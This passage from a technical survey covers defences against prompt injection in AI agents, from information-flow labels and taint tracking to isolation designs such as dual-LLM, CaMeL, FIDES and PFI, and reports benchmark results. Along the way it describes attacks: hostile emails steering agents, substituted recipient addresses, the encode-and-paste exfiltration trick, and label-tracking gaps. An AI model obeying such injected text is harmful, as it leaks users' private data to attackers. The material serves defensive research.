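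Similarly, when an agent's program endorses one fact from an email, the endorsement covers only actions that depend on that fact and on nothing else in the email. If the program endorses a meeting date and then clears the whole session, an untrusted sender can influence later actions through the rest of the message.

### Endorsing after a check

Programs often endorse a value only if it passes a test, as when a website checks a visitor's input before using it in a database query. Askarov and Myers call this *checked endorsement*. In their example, a server must keep new data secret until an embargo ends. It releases the data if the time given in the request is later than the end of the embargo, so anyone can get the data early by giving a false time.

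The repaired server endorses the requested time only after checking against its own clock that the time is not in the future. A requester can still give any past time, but this no longer matters, because if the requested time is after the embargo and not in the future, the embargo has ended.

The check may depend on the value being endorsed, but everything else it uses must be trusted. If the attacker controls both u and u′, the rules reject a program that endorses u when it equals u′, because the attacker can make them match. An agent therefore shouldn't check an invoice against a second document from the same stranger. Nor should it trust a supplier's account number because it matches the one on the supplier's website, if the attacker could have written both numbers.

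Askarov and Myers also show that a checked endorsement is equivalent to two ordinary ones, first of the check's verdict and then, if the verdict is favourable, of the value. A filter used to clear taint can pass the robustness test if fixed code calls it on every email and it receives no other untrusted text, but the system is then endorsing the filter's verdict as well as the email. In the embargo example, the verdict comes from comparing two numbers, and no request can make that comparison come out wrong. If the filter is a language model, a hostile email could cause it to give the wrong verdict.

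### The password checker and transparent endorsement

Robustness restricts who can trigger an endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues found that this isn't enough, because endorsing data that contains secrets is dangerous even when trusted code does it. Their main example is a password checker, shown here with the labels used for agents.

| Step | What the code does | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
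| 1 | Receives `guess` from the person logging in | untrusted, secret |
| 2 | `g := endorse(guess)` | trusted, secret |
| 3 | `r := (g == password)` | trusted, secret |
| 4 | Returns `declassify(r)` | trusted, public |

Every step passes the older checks. Step 4 is necessary because the person has to find out whether the login worked. Step 2 is necessary because robust declassification doesn't allow an untrusted guess to influence what step 4 releases. Giving the guess a secret label seems sensible, since a correct guess is a password.

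The mistake is that a variable labelled secret may receive any secret, including the password itself. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can call the checker with `password` as the guess. The checker then compares the password with itself, returns true, and logs in someone who does not know it. In step 2, the program treats the password as the visitor's own guess, although the visitor could not have read it.

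An agent gives attackers the same opportunity. An attacker cannot open the user's password file, but can send an email asking the agent to copy the file's contents into a login form.

Cecchetti and colleagues use the term *opaque write* for influencing data that one cannot read. Their remedy, *transparent endorsement*, lets a program endorse data only if whoever wrote the data could have read it. In the password checker, the programmer has to label the guess as public, meaning that the person who typed it can read it. The password can't flow into a public variable, so the check on the code rejects the fraudulent call.

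In symbols, let I(x) and C(x) be the integrity and confidentiality parts of the label on x. As before, trusted is below untrusted (T ⊑ U) and public is below secret (L ⊑ H). The *voice* function, written ∇, gives the minimum integrity that data of a given confidentiality must already have before a program may endorse it. With two levels of each kind, ∇(L) = U and ∇(H) = T. A program may endorse x to a new label n if

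I(x) ⊑ I(n) ⊔ ∇(C(x) ⊔ C(pc))

Two further conditions are that confidentiality stays the same, C(x) = C(n), and that pc ⊑ n. The second condition includes the robustness requirement, because pc can be below a trusted label only if pc is also trusted.

When the guess is labelled secret, the main condition becomes U ⊑ T ⊔ T. The right-hand side equals T, and untrusted is not below trusted, so the condition fails. When the guess and the pc are both public, the condition becomes U ⊑ T ⊔ U. The right-hand side equals U, so the condition holds.

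Cecchetti and colleagues also built the repaired checker into a memo-sharing web application. The application's login function endorses the username and password guess. The checker allows this because the person logging in can see both.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Robust declassification requires data to have enough integrity before a program may declassify it. Its counterpart, transparent endorsement, requires that data not be too secret before a program may endorse it. Cecchetti and colleagues combine the two conditions into *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted message into one with a related meaning without reading either.

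Their second example, a sealed-bid auction, shows the connection. Alice submits a secret bid. Bob can't read it, but he submits a bid defined as Alice's plus one. If the auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid, Bob wins at the lowest possible price.

The same trick could work on a purchasing agent. Suppose a supplier sends a quote that reads "one dollar less than your lowest other offer", and the agent works out the figure from the other offers in its inbox. The number looks like an ordinary price, but it contains information the supplier never had. Transparent endorsement forbids the agent's program from endorsing it.

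With two levels of trust and two of secrecy, the combined rules allow the following downgrades, as long as trusted code makes the decision without using secrets.

| Label on the data | Endorse? | Declassify? |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | unnecessary | unnecessary |
| untrusted, public | allowed | unnecessary |
| trusted, secret | unnecessary | allowed |
| untrusted, secret | forbidden | forbidden |

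Data in the last row is both untrusted and secret, and Cecchetti and colleagues prove that it has to stay that way. An agent's context gets this label as soon as the agent combines a stranger's text with a private file, as the agent sorting bug reports did when it read the project's passwords. Under nonmalleable flow, nothing the model writes in that context can ever be endorsed or declassified, so the program should endorse untrusted items before they mix with private data. A maintainer could still decide, outside the session, to release the file itself, because the file's own label is trusted and secret.

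Real systems have more than two levels, and whether data is secret depends on who is trying to read it. An email from Marco is private, but Marco can read it, so endorsing it is transparent to him. When labels list possible writers and permitted readers, an endorsement is transparent only if every untrusted writer is also a permitted reader. In the earlier example of the unanswered emails, the agent wrote a draft after reading messages from Priya and Marco. Both could have influenced the draft, but only Alex may read it. If Priya and Marco both count as untrusted, the program may endorse either email separately, but not the draft.

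Noninterference and related properties usually don't cover what an attacker can learn from a program that stops or hangs. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) extends the nonmalleable conditions to this case. One of the extended conditions bars secrets from influencing an attacker's control over whether the program continues. Agents can leak information in a similar way, because a stranger who receives no reply may infer that a label check blocked it.

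### What the conditions leave open

None of these conditions can establish that a piece of content is harmless. Removing the first test from the self-clearing program gives:

`y := endorse(z)`

`if y then v := declassify(w)`

If z is public, this version satisfies qualified robustness and nonmalleable flow, because trusted code always performs the endorsement and the attacker could read the value. But the attacker still sets z, and z determines whether the secret is released. The program satisfies the rules because, by writing `endorse`, the programmer has asserted that any value of z is acceptable. If that assertion is false, the program is insecure but still satisfies the rules.

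An agent that automatically endorses every incoming email would pass the robustness test in the same way. The test can therefore rule out a method of clearing taint but can't show that a method is safe. Myers and colleagues say that robustness doesn't fully settle whether a release is secure.

An endorsement is easier to justify for some data than for others. In Battleship, every square on the board is a legitimate move, so the programmer can consider all the possibilities in advance. If an agent is choosing between two meeting times that the user has already approved, either answer is fine. But nobody can say that every possible email is safe, because some contain instructions that the model will follow.

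These proofs also do not apply directly to a language model, because they rely on checking every line of code, including the lines that decide when to endorse. A model contains no such lines, so the rules can apply only to the surrounding program, with each model output carrying the label of its whole context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, enforces a form of robust endorsement, partly by forbidding code written by the language model from endorsing anything. However, it does not yet define this property precisely in terms of what an agent can be observed to do.

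## How did earlier systems let a tainted program recover?

Operating systems had a form of sticky taint long before AI agents. A process (a running copy of a program) that read low-integrity data lost the right to change important files. Most designers never gave the process that right back. Instead, they exempted a few trusted programs, moved single files or values across the boundary between low and high integrity, or used a separate, disposable process for the risky reading. Where a running program could clear taint, someone had set the rules for doing so before the program read anything.

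### The low-water mark

Biba's low-water-mark policy (1977) gives every process and every file an integrity level, with the most trusted level at the top. When process s reads file o, its level changes as follows:

new level of s = min(old level of s, level of o)

A process may modify a file only if the file's level is no higher than the process's own. Taking the minimum of two levels here is the same operation as the join that taints an agent session, because the two scales run in opposite directions. The policy guarantees that however many processes and files data passes through, the last file's level is no higher than the first's.

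Once a process's level drops, it never rises, so the only way to recover is to restart the process. A process can even disable itself by reading something that makes it lose access to files it needs.

Biba also described two policies that avoid this. Under strict integrity, the system blocks the risky read, so the process keeps its level but doesn't get the data. Under the ring policy, the process can read anything and keep its level, but the program has to check what it reads. Agent designers have much the same choice between hiding untrusted text from the planner model, tainting the session, and relying on the model to handle the text safely.

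LOMAC brought the low-water mark to ordinary Linux machines in 2000. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) describes two levels, high for system programs and configuration files, and low for users' files, downloads and the network. A file's level never changes. A high process drops to low when it reads a low file or receives network data, and LOMAC never raises it again. A low process, like a tainted agent session, isn't necessarily compromised, but Fraser notes that LOMAC cannot tell whether it is.

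### Programs that lock themselves out

The low-water mark can take away a program's access to a file it created and is still writing. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, call this *self-revocation*. Most programs can handle being refused when they try to open a file, but they aren't written to handle a refusal halfway through writing one, so they may crash or leave the file corrupted.

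Temporary files caused similar trouble in LOMAC. Every file in Linux's shared temporary directory counted as low, whoever had created it. A compiler that saved intermediate results there and read them back would lose its high level because of its own output. Fraser reports that such programs could not run at the high level.

Pipelines, in which one program passes its output directly to another, failed more quietly. In a mailing-list message titled *LWM*, Fraser (2000) recalls listing the running processes and piping the list to a viewer. The listing program read some low-integrity system information, dropped to low integrity, and could no longer write to the high-integrity pipe, so the viewer showed an empty screen with no explanation. Fraser first fixed this by demoting all the programs in a pipeline together, which let the data through but spread the taint.

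Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* instead describes a system that tracks which processes would lose access to something they are using if they opened a lower-integrity file, and refuses to let them open it. The program then fails at a point where it can handle the failure. An agent's program could similarly stop before a read that would block an action the task still needs, and ask the user whether to go ahead.

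### Exemptions for trusted programs

Some programs have to read low-integrity data and then change high-integrity files. On Linux, the logging program copies messages from any process into the protected system log, and another program updates network settings using instructions from a remote server. LOMAC kept a short list of such programs and never demoted them. The list also included the remote login program sshd, because administrators could not otherwise manage a machine remotely.

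These exemptions prevented taint instead of removing it, so they did not help a listed program that was already at the low level. If an attacker took over a listed program running at the high level, LOMAC offered no protection.

An administrator brought in a downloaded software update with `lup`, a file-copying program on the trusted list. `lup` copied one low file into the high area, presumably after the administrator had checked the file. The program worked only when started from a high process, so a tainted process could not use it to promote its own files.

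*Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) narrowed these exemptions in UMIP, a successor to LOMAC. The administrator could separately allow a program to keep its level after it received network traffic, received data from a low process, or read a low file. UMIP also recorded whether a protected file had received data from a low process. Only a high process could clear that mark, and only by running a special utility, so that nobody would clear it by accident.

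UMIP kept this mark separate from the file's protection. A system log, for example, contains text from untrusted sources, but an intruder still shouldn't be able to rewrite it. With a single integrity level, a designer must either label the log trusted or leave it unprotected. An agent's notes file raises the same problem, because its contents may be tainted while the right to edit it remains restricted.

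Some evidence suggests that people could live with permanent demotion. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on a colleague's workstation without mentioning it, and the colleague, a highly experienced user, had not noticed 11 days later. But the colleague used the machine only lightly in that time, and LOMAC was unobtrusive partly because it protected so little. Ordinary users' programs ran at the low level anyway, and LOMAC did nothing to stop one low-level program from damaging another's files. An agent's user wants protection for files like these, including emails and documents, so LOMAC's trade-off between protection and convenience would suit agents poorly.

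### Certified procedures

Clark and Wilson (1987) designed a model for business records, where the main worries are fraud and error. Users can change trusted data only by running certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.

Unchecked input, such as an invoice a clerk types in, becomes trusted data only through a procedure that someone has certified for this purpose. For every possible input, the procedure must either produce valid trusted data or reject the input. An invoice procedure might confirm that the supplier is on file and that the amount matches an order, then record the payment using the bank account already on file. The person who certifies a procedure must not run it.

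The certified procedure therefore removes taint from one item without giving the clerk wider powers. The weak point is certification, which happens outside the computer. Someone has to examine the code and convince themselves that it handles every input correctly, and repeat this whenever the code changes. This is feasible for a short procedure but takes a great deal of work for a large program.

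### Perl's pattern match

Perl, a scripting language once common on websites, offers a much easier way to clear taint. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) explains that in Perl's taint mode, taint belongs to a value and spreads to other values through expressions. If a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command, Perl stops the program with a fatal error.

The usual way to clean a value is to match it against a pattern and keep the part that matched. Perl's security manual gives this example:

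`if ($data =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/) { $data = $1; }`

The pattern accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots, which excludes characters that have a special meaning to the shell. Perl treats the matched text, `$1`, as clean. But the pattern `/.+/`, which matches almost any text, would also clear the taint, and the manual warns that Perl does not check for patterns this permissive.

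Any line of the program can remove taint this way, and nobody has to certify it. Perl can require a programmer to write a check, but it can't verify that the check is adequate.

Even a careful pattern may be adequate for only one purpose. The example pattern keeps shell commands out, but it allows every character in an attacker's email address. If an agent used it to clear a recipient's address, the agent could still send private mail to the attacker. Perl marks the value as clean without recording which uses the programmer intended.

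### Short-lived processes and named owners

Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, research operating systems from the 2000s, addressed a problem with long-running servers. A web server handles many users, so if it takes on a label from each user's data, it soon carries everyone's labels and can't send anything to anyone.

Asbestos divided such a server into event processes. *Transparent DIFC* (Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates, 2022) describes these as small, independent subprocesses, each with its own labels. The event process that handles Alice's request carries the label for her data, and the one that handles Bob's request never touches that data. When Alice's event process ends, its memory and taint disappear. The underlying server stays untainted because it never read the data.

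These systems let programs own labels so that Alice's page can still be sent to her. In Flume, a label is a set of tags, and the program that creates a tag t controls two rights over it. The right t⁺ lets a process add the tag to its label, and t⁻ lets a process remove it. Suppose t marks Alice's private data. The process that builds her page needs only t⁺. A small gateway program holds t⁻. It checks that the logged-in user is Alice, then removes the tag and sends the page. Even if the page-building code has a bug or is malicious, it can't send the data anywhere else.

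These rules apply to secrets. Flume also had integrity tags, which worked like a stamp of approval, so the powerful right for these tags was the right to add one.

In HiStar, a virus scanner could read all of a user's files but could not send anything over the network. A small wrapper program owned the user's label and passed on the scanner's verdict. The user had to trust the wrapper but not the scanner, which is much larger and has to process hostile files.

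Asbestos could leak secrets because it automatically raised a process's label when the process received a tainted message. Suppose a program knows a secret bit and has two untainted helpers. It sends a tainted message to the left helper if the bit is 0 and to the right helper if it is 1. The helper that receives the message can no longer report to the outside, but the other still can, so an observer learns the bit by seeing which helper reports. HiStar and Flume avoided this by making processes change their labels explicitly. Agent sessions' labels usually rise automatically, so they are open to similar leaks.

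The larger problem was the work required of programmers, who had to decide where each event process began and ended and which code should own which tags. Flume's developers changed only about 2% of a wiki's code to run it on their system, but the wiki ran 30–40% slower. Liu and colleagues say the whole approach has seen little to no adoption and blame the need to redesign or modify programs.

Their own system tries to avoid that work by reading the log messages that programs already write. When a server logs that Bob has signed in, the system switches that process's label from Alice's to Bob's. The method assumes that the attacker has not taken over the server, since a hijacked program could change its own label by writing a false log entry. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that has read a stranger's text, so its program shouldn't reset labels just because the model reports that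 it has started a new task.

### LIO and label creep

LIO is a Haskell library that tracks labels while a program runs. Each computation has a *current label*, which rises to cover everything the computation has read. *Label creep* is the rise of this label until the computation can no longer do anything useful. An agent session that reads one untrusted email and then can't send a message has the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a related "label explosion" in agents, where every piece of data ends up with every label because a model mixes all its inputs.

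LIO addresses this with `toLabeled`, a function that runs a sub-task with its own current label. The function returns the sub-task's result in a labelled container. The caller can store the container or pass it on, but takes on the container's label only if it opens the container.

| Step | Sub-task's current label | Caller's current label |
|---|---|---|
| The caller starts a sub-task with `toLabeled` | trusted | trusted |
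| The sub-task reads a web page and writes a summary | untrusted | trusted |
| The caller receives the sealed summary | ended | trusted |
| The caller gives the sealed summary to a tool that checks its label | ended | trusted |
| The caller opens the summary | ended | untrusted |

The summary is still as untrusted as the page. `toLabeled` only keeps the caller from inheriting taint from data it doesn't read. To remove taint, code must lower the label, which LIO allows only with a *privilege*, a value that stands for the authority of a particular owner.

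The original `toLabeled` also leaked information, because the caller waited for the sub-task to finish. A secret could determine whether the sub-task returned or ran forever, so whether the caller ever continued revealed something about the secret. The later concurrent version of the LIO library replaced `toLabeled` with separate threads, and a caller must raise its own label before waiting for one.

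Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) used LIO to build an agent system in *Language-Based Agent Control*. The model writes Haskell programs and can hand untrusted text to a sub-agent inside `toLabeled`. The sub-agent can still use tools, subject to checks on its current label. They tested four models on tasks from AgentDojo's Slack suite, running each model 735 times. To simulate the worst case, they made every sub-agent that received an injection carry out the attacker's instructions.

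With LIO's checks on, no injections succeeded, compared with 16–42% with them off, depending on the model. But even with the reading of untrusted content isolated, the policies still blocked legitimate actions, so the models completed only 40–48% of the tasks, compared with 67–76% with the checks off.

### System high

The military rule known as *system high* allows label creep from the start by giving everything on a machine the level of the most sensitive data on it. An unclassified lunch menu on a machine that holds secret data is treated as secret until a person reviews it and approves its release.

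The rule doesn't require tracking labels within the machine, but it depends on human reviewers being reliable, and they can miss things. Automatic review is not a safe substitute, because the machine may have altered any feature of a file that a checking program relies on, including its format and markings. Organisations have used automatic release systems anyway, either overlooking the risk or accepting it.

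The same difficulty arises when a tainted agent session asks for permission to send a document. The session may have written both the document and the explanation of why sending it is safe. A reviewer who sees only these two has no independent evidence, and needs the original sources or a trusted record of what the session did.

### Why certification doesn't carry over to a language model

Several of these practices suit agents well. The authority to clear taint should lie outside the tainted session, as robust declassification also requires, and each use should clear one item rather than the whole session. Keeping a session clean by reading untrusted content outside it is also better than cleaning it afterwards.

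A language model can't replace Clark and Wilson's certified procedure. A procedure that processes invoices, for example, is fixed code. The invoice determines which branch runs but can't add one, so an examiner can check every case in advance. A language model's weights are also fixed, but the text in its context determines its task, and that text includes the untrusted input. An examiner would have to show that the model behaves correctly for every possible email, including emails written to change what it does.

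In UMIP, Li and colleagues let programs that only display a file, such as text editors, keep their high level after reading an untrusted one. A text editor may have a bug that a hostile file can exploit, but a programmer can fix the bug. A model that reads the same file is more like a command shell, which runs the commands it finds there. The model is meant to follow instructions in text, so its developers can't simply remove that ability as they would a bug.

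*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar point about permissions. The developer of a phone app with a fixed purpose can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's purpose comes from the user's request and can change during the work, so nobody can list every permission it will need in advance.

A designer can still certify the ordinary code around the model. For example, when a model reads an email to choose between two approved meeting times, a few lines of code can reject any other answer, and an examiner can check that they do so for every possible output. The email may still influence which of the two times the model picks.

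## Can the planner model avoid reading untrusted text?

A session stays untainted if its planner model never reads untrusted text. Several designs give the planner a variable name in place of, for example, an email's contents, and pass the contents to a second model that cannot call tools. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and found that a planner could choose its steps this way in 77 of them. Agents complete fewer in practice, and hiding text cannot remove the taint from a session whose planner has already read it.

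### The dual-LLM pattern

The basic design, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), splits an assistant between two models. The planner model takes the user's request and calls tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the text and carries out the planner's requests.

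If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

1. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into that request.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
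4. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can act on it. The summary must also stay hidden from the planner, because it could repeat the instruction. Willison made an exception for answers from a fixed list, which the controller can check. He still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

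The pattern controls which tools the agent calls but not the values it passes to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner decides to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, although the planner never read the notes.

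### CaMeL: the whole plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is Google DeepMind's answer to that problem. Its planner sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. For a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague called Dana, the program might be:

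`emails = read_emails(number=3)`

`summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)`

`send_message(to="Dana", message=summary)`

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that list a value's sources and permitted readers. In older security work, a capability is a token that gives its holder a right to use something. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's capabilities instead describe data, which makes them much like labels.

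In the example, `emails` is untrusted because outsiders wrote the messages, and `summary` inherits its tags. The name "Dana" came from the user's request, so it is trusted. Before the last line runs, the interpreter compares these tags with the policy for sending messages. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow the call. If the policy also requires that Dana be permitted to read the emails, it might not allow the call, and the system can then ask the user. For the document Bob requested, the recipient's address came from the meeting notes, so either policy would catch the substitution.

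*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes CaMeL's basic guarantee as *control-flow integrity*. The user's request and other trusted information determine the program, and the agent can take only steps that the program contains. A hostile email may affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step. This holds even without policies, which are there to control the values that go into each step.

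CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can first look at the output to see how it is laid out. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool in their benchmarks. But Willison notes that the design benefits privacy, because the company that hosts the planner never receives the user's emails, and a smaller model on the user's device could read them.

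### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the session

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner choose one step at a time and see some of the results. If ℓ is the label on a piece of a tool's result and c is the context label, the rule is:

if ℓ ⊑ c, show the piece to the planner; otherwise store it in a new variable and show only the variable's name

Data with a higher label than the context never enters it, so the context's label doesn't rise. This rule applies separately to each part of a result. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner can see the trusted dates and amounts but not the descriptions, which a stranger may have written.

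When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the program fills in the contents together with their own label, so a single call can combine a trusted decision, a trusted recipient and an untrusted message. The basic planner cannot do this, because everything it writes takes the label of its whole context.

The first three rows of this table show how the agent completes the request to summarise three emails. The last row shows what happens if the planner reads the emails itself.

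| The planner's call | What the planner sees | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=3)` | the name `#read_emails_0` | trusted |
| `query_llm("Summarise", #read_emails_0)` | the name `#query_llm_0` | trusted |
| `send_message(to="Dana", message=#query_llm_0)` | confirmation | trusted |
| Alternative second step: `inspect(#read_emails_0)` | the emails in full | untrusted |

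The office assistant described earlier could not send its user's manager a summary after reading an outsider's email, but with FIDES it can. The policy that Costa and colleagues used for messages allows one to be sent if the decision to send it is trusted, even if the recipient was not a reader of the original emails.

Once the planner inspects hidden untrusted text, the session stays tainted, like any other session that has read untrusted text. FIDES also stops hiding most later tool results, because an untrusted result's integrity label is no longer higher than the context's.

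### How many tasks survive

The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks FIDES completed with its checks on and no attacks. The last column is the share of tasks a planner could do without reading the untrusted text. That share is roughly the most FIDES could complete in these tests, which did not use its option of restricting the quarantined model's answers.

| Suite | FIDES with GPT-4o | FIDES with o1 | Plannable without reading |
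|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 59.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 41.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 52.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 47.6 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

With results weighted by the number of tasks, FIDES completed about 52% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 41% for the basic planner under the same checks and 82% for an agent with no protection. With o1, the figures were 62%, 45% and 81%. FIDES therefore recovered about a quarter of the basic planner's loss in task completion with GPT-4o and almost half with o1.

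With o1, the banking and Slack scores are close to the limit, so a better model alone would add little there. The workspace and travel scores have more room to improve. Many of GPT-4o's failures were mistakes in handling variables, such as confusing their names. These mistakes also explain why FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel, where the lenient policy had barely lowered the basic planner's score.

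No real injection succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, but Costa and colleagues discounted them all after inspecting them. With the checks off, 21 real injections succeeded, because the planner could inspect a hidden variable, read the attacker's instructions and continue working. No real injection succeeded against a simpler version that could not inspect variables, even without the checks, but it completed fewer tasks.

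These results depend on a fairly permissive policy. For actions such as payments, Costa and colleagues checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted, not whether its arguments were. When an AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, FIDES may therefore pay whatever account the file names. Requiring trusted arguments as well would block payments to a forged account number, but it would also block the legitimate payment.

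CaMeL's published result looks much better. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

A later rerun on banking tasks found a much larger loss. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 tasks, without attacks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs (66.7%) without policy checks and 18 (37.5%) with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without checks and 18 with them. The 95% confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either side because there are only 16 tasks. This result also isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, since an unusually high share of banking tasks depend on untrusted text. Still, both models completed 37.5% of runs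 with the checks on, which suggests that the policy rather than the model set the limit.

Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori. It also writes its program before reading any real data, but the program may mark particular values for endorsement. With label checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs (75%) with GPT-5.2. Its score was the same with Qwen3.7-plus, and fell to 62.5% when the researchers removed endorsement. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

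Newer models cope better with planning in advance, but they still complete fewer tasks that way. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialised agents. They turned off all security policies, so any loss came from the restrictions on planning. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points.

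The security results come mostly from fixed collections of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that twelve defences based on training or filtering also did well in such tests, but when other researchers designed attacks against each one, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Checks in ordinary code should be harder to defeat, since persuading a model doesn't change them. But Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive attack only against Progent, a system that restricts tool calls by rule, so the result provides little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES.

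### Values the attacker still controls

Isolation keeps a stranger from choosing the agent's actions, but the stranger can still affect what those actions contain. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a stranger uses an email to make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A policy could require the outgoing message to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of untrusted mail.

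*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this kind of attack *data injection*. The attacker supplies a false fact or a phishing link, which the agent then uses in an ordinary task. The paper's system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), also has a planner that receives only names, such as `#DATA0`, and a separate agent that reads the text. The reading agent has its own access token with few permissions or none. If an attacker takes over the reading agent, a service such as Google Drive will refuse its requests for private files.

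PFI alerts the user whenever the planner puts untrusted data into a privileged tool call or the final answer. The alert shows the data, where it came from and how the agent is about to use it. In the example of Bob's document, the user would see an address taken from the meeting notes and could notice that it was wrong.

On a version of AgentDojo with added data-injection attacks, PFI completed 61.9% of tasks without an attack succeeding, compared with 12.4% for an unprotected agent. Kim and colleagues reported that no attack succeeded, but they counted an attack as blocked whenever PFI raised an alert, because the user might refuse. The protection would be much weaker for a user who approved every alert. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks about every tool call.

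PFI also took 63% longer on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens. Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the unprotected agent completed and PFI did not. In 76% of them the planner had mishandled the hidden data, most often by using an invalid variable name. GPT-4o made similar mistakes in FIDES.

None of these designs can prevent an attack in which the user carries out the harmful step. Willison describes an injection that makes the assistant encode private text and tell the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. This works even if the quarantined model has no tools, as long as its output is shown to the user.

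### Steps that depend on the text

A program written in advance can include branches for choices that the planner foresees. In the earlier task of checking three emails for a meeting request, the program can have the quarantined model check for a request and create the calendar event only if it finds one. The sender then decides whether that step runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*, and CaMeL's basic guarantee permits it because both outcomes were in the program from the start. The condition still depends on untrusted text, so a policy may block a consequential action inside the branch.

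A planner cannot prepare in this way for a request to complete whatever tasks are due in a to-do list, though CaMeL's planner sometimes tries. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the rerun by Garby and colleagues, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The program was fixed, as CaMeL requires, but the file's contents determined which tools it called. Two attacks succeeded through this loop when policy checks were off.

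Researchers disagree about how common such tasks are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 AgentDojo tasks that need a new plan partway through, whereas Costa and colleagues class 20 as data-dependent. The difference probably comes from their definitions, since a program with branches can handle some tasks that no single fixed sequence of actions can.

AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks, all of which require replanning. The agent also has to follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn because it depends heavily on its first plan. AgentDojo therefore probably understates how much this kind of planning reduces task completion in open-ended work. Much of what people want a browser agent to do is read an unfamiliar web page and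 then decide what to do next.

### Gaps in the tracking

Label checks depend on an accurate record of where each value came from. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some flows of information because it updates a variable's label only in the branch that runs. This flaw was known in ordinary programs in the 1970s. This short program, a standard example of the flaw, reveals whether a secret account balance is above a threshold.

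| Line of code | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| `rich = True; tmp = True` | both are public | both are public |
| `if balance > threshold: tmp = False` | `tmp` becomes false and secret | skipped; `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | skipped; `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and public |
| `if rich: send_email(...)` | sends the email | sends nothing |

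The email goes out only if the balance is high, so its arrival reveals the secret. Yet `rich` is labeled public in both runs, and the check before sending passes. When the balance is high, the third line affects `rich` by *not* running, and the interpreter doesn't record that.

A standard remedy is to stop the program when code inside a secret branch tries to change a public variable, as the second line does when the balance is high. Stopping can reveal that the balance was high, but it leaks at most one bit per run.

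An attacker cannot write CaMeL's program, so this flaw is exploitable only if the planner happens to produce code with the right structure. Another gap that Garby and colleagues found seems more likely to matter in practice. If a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted. Programs routinely build messages from templates, so taint could disappear without anyone deciding to endorse the value.

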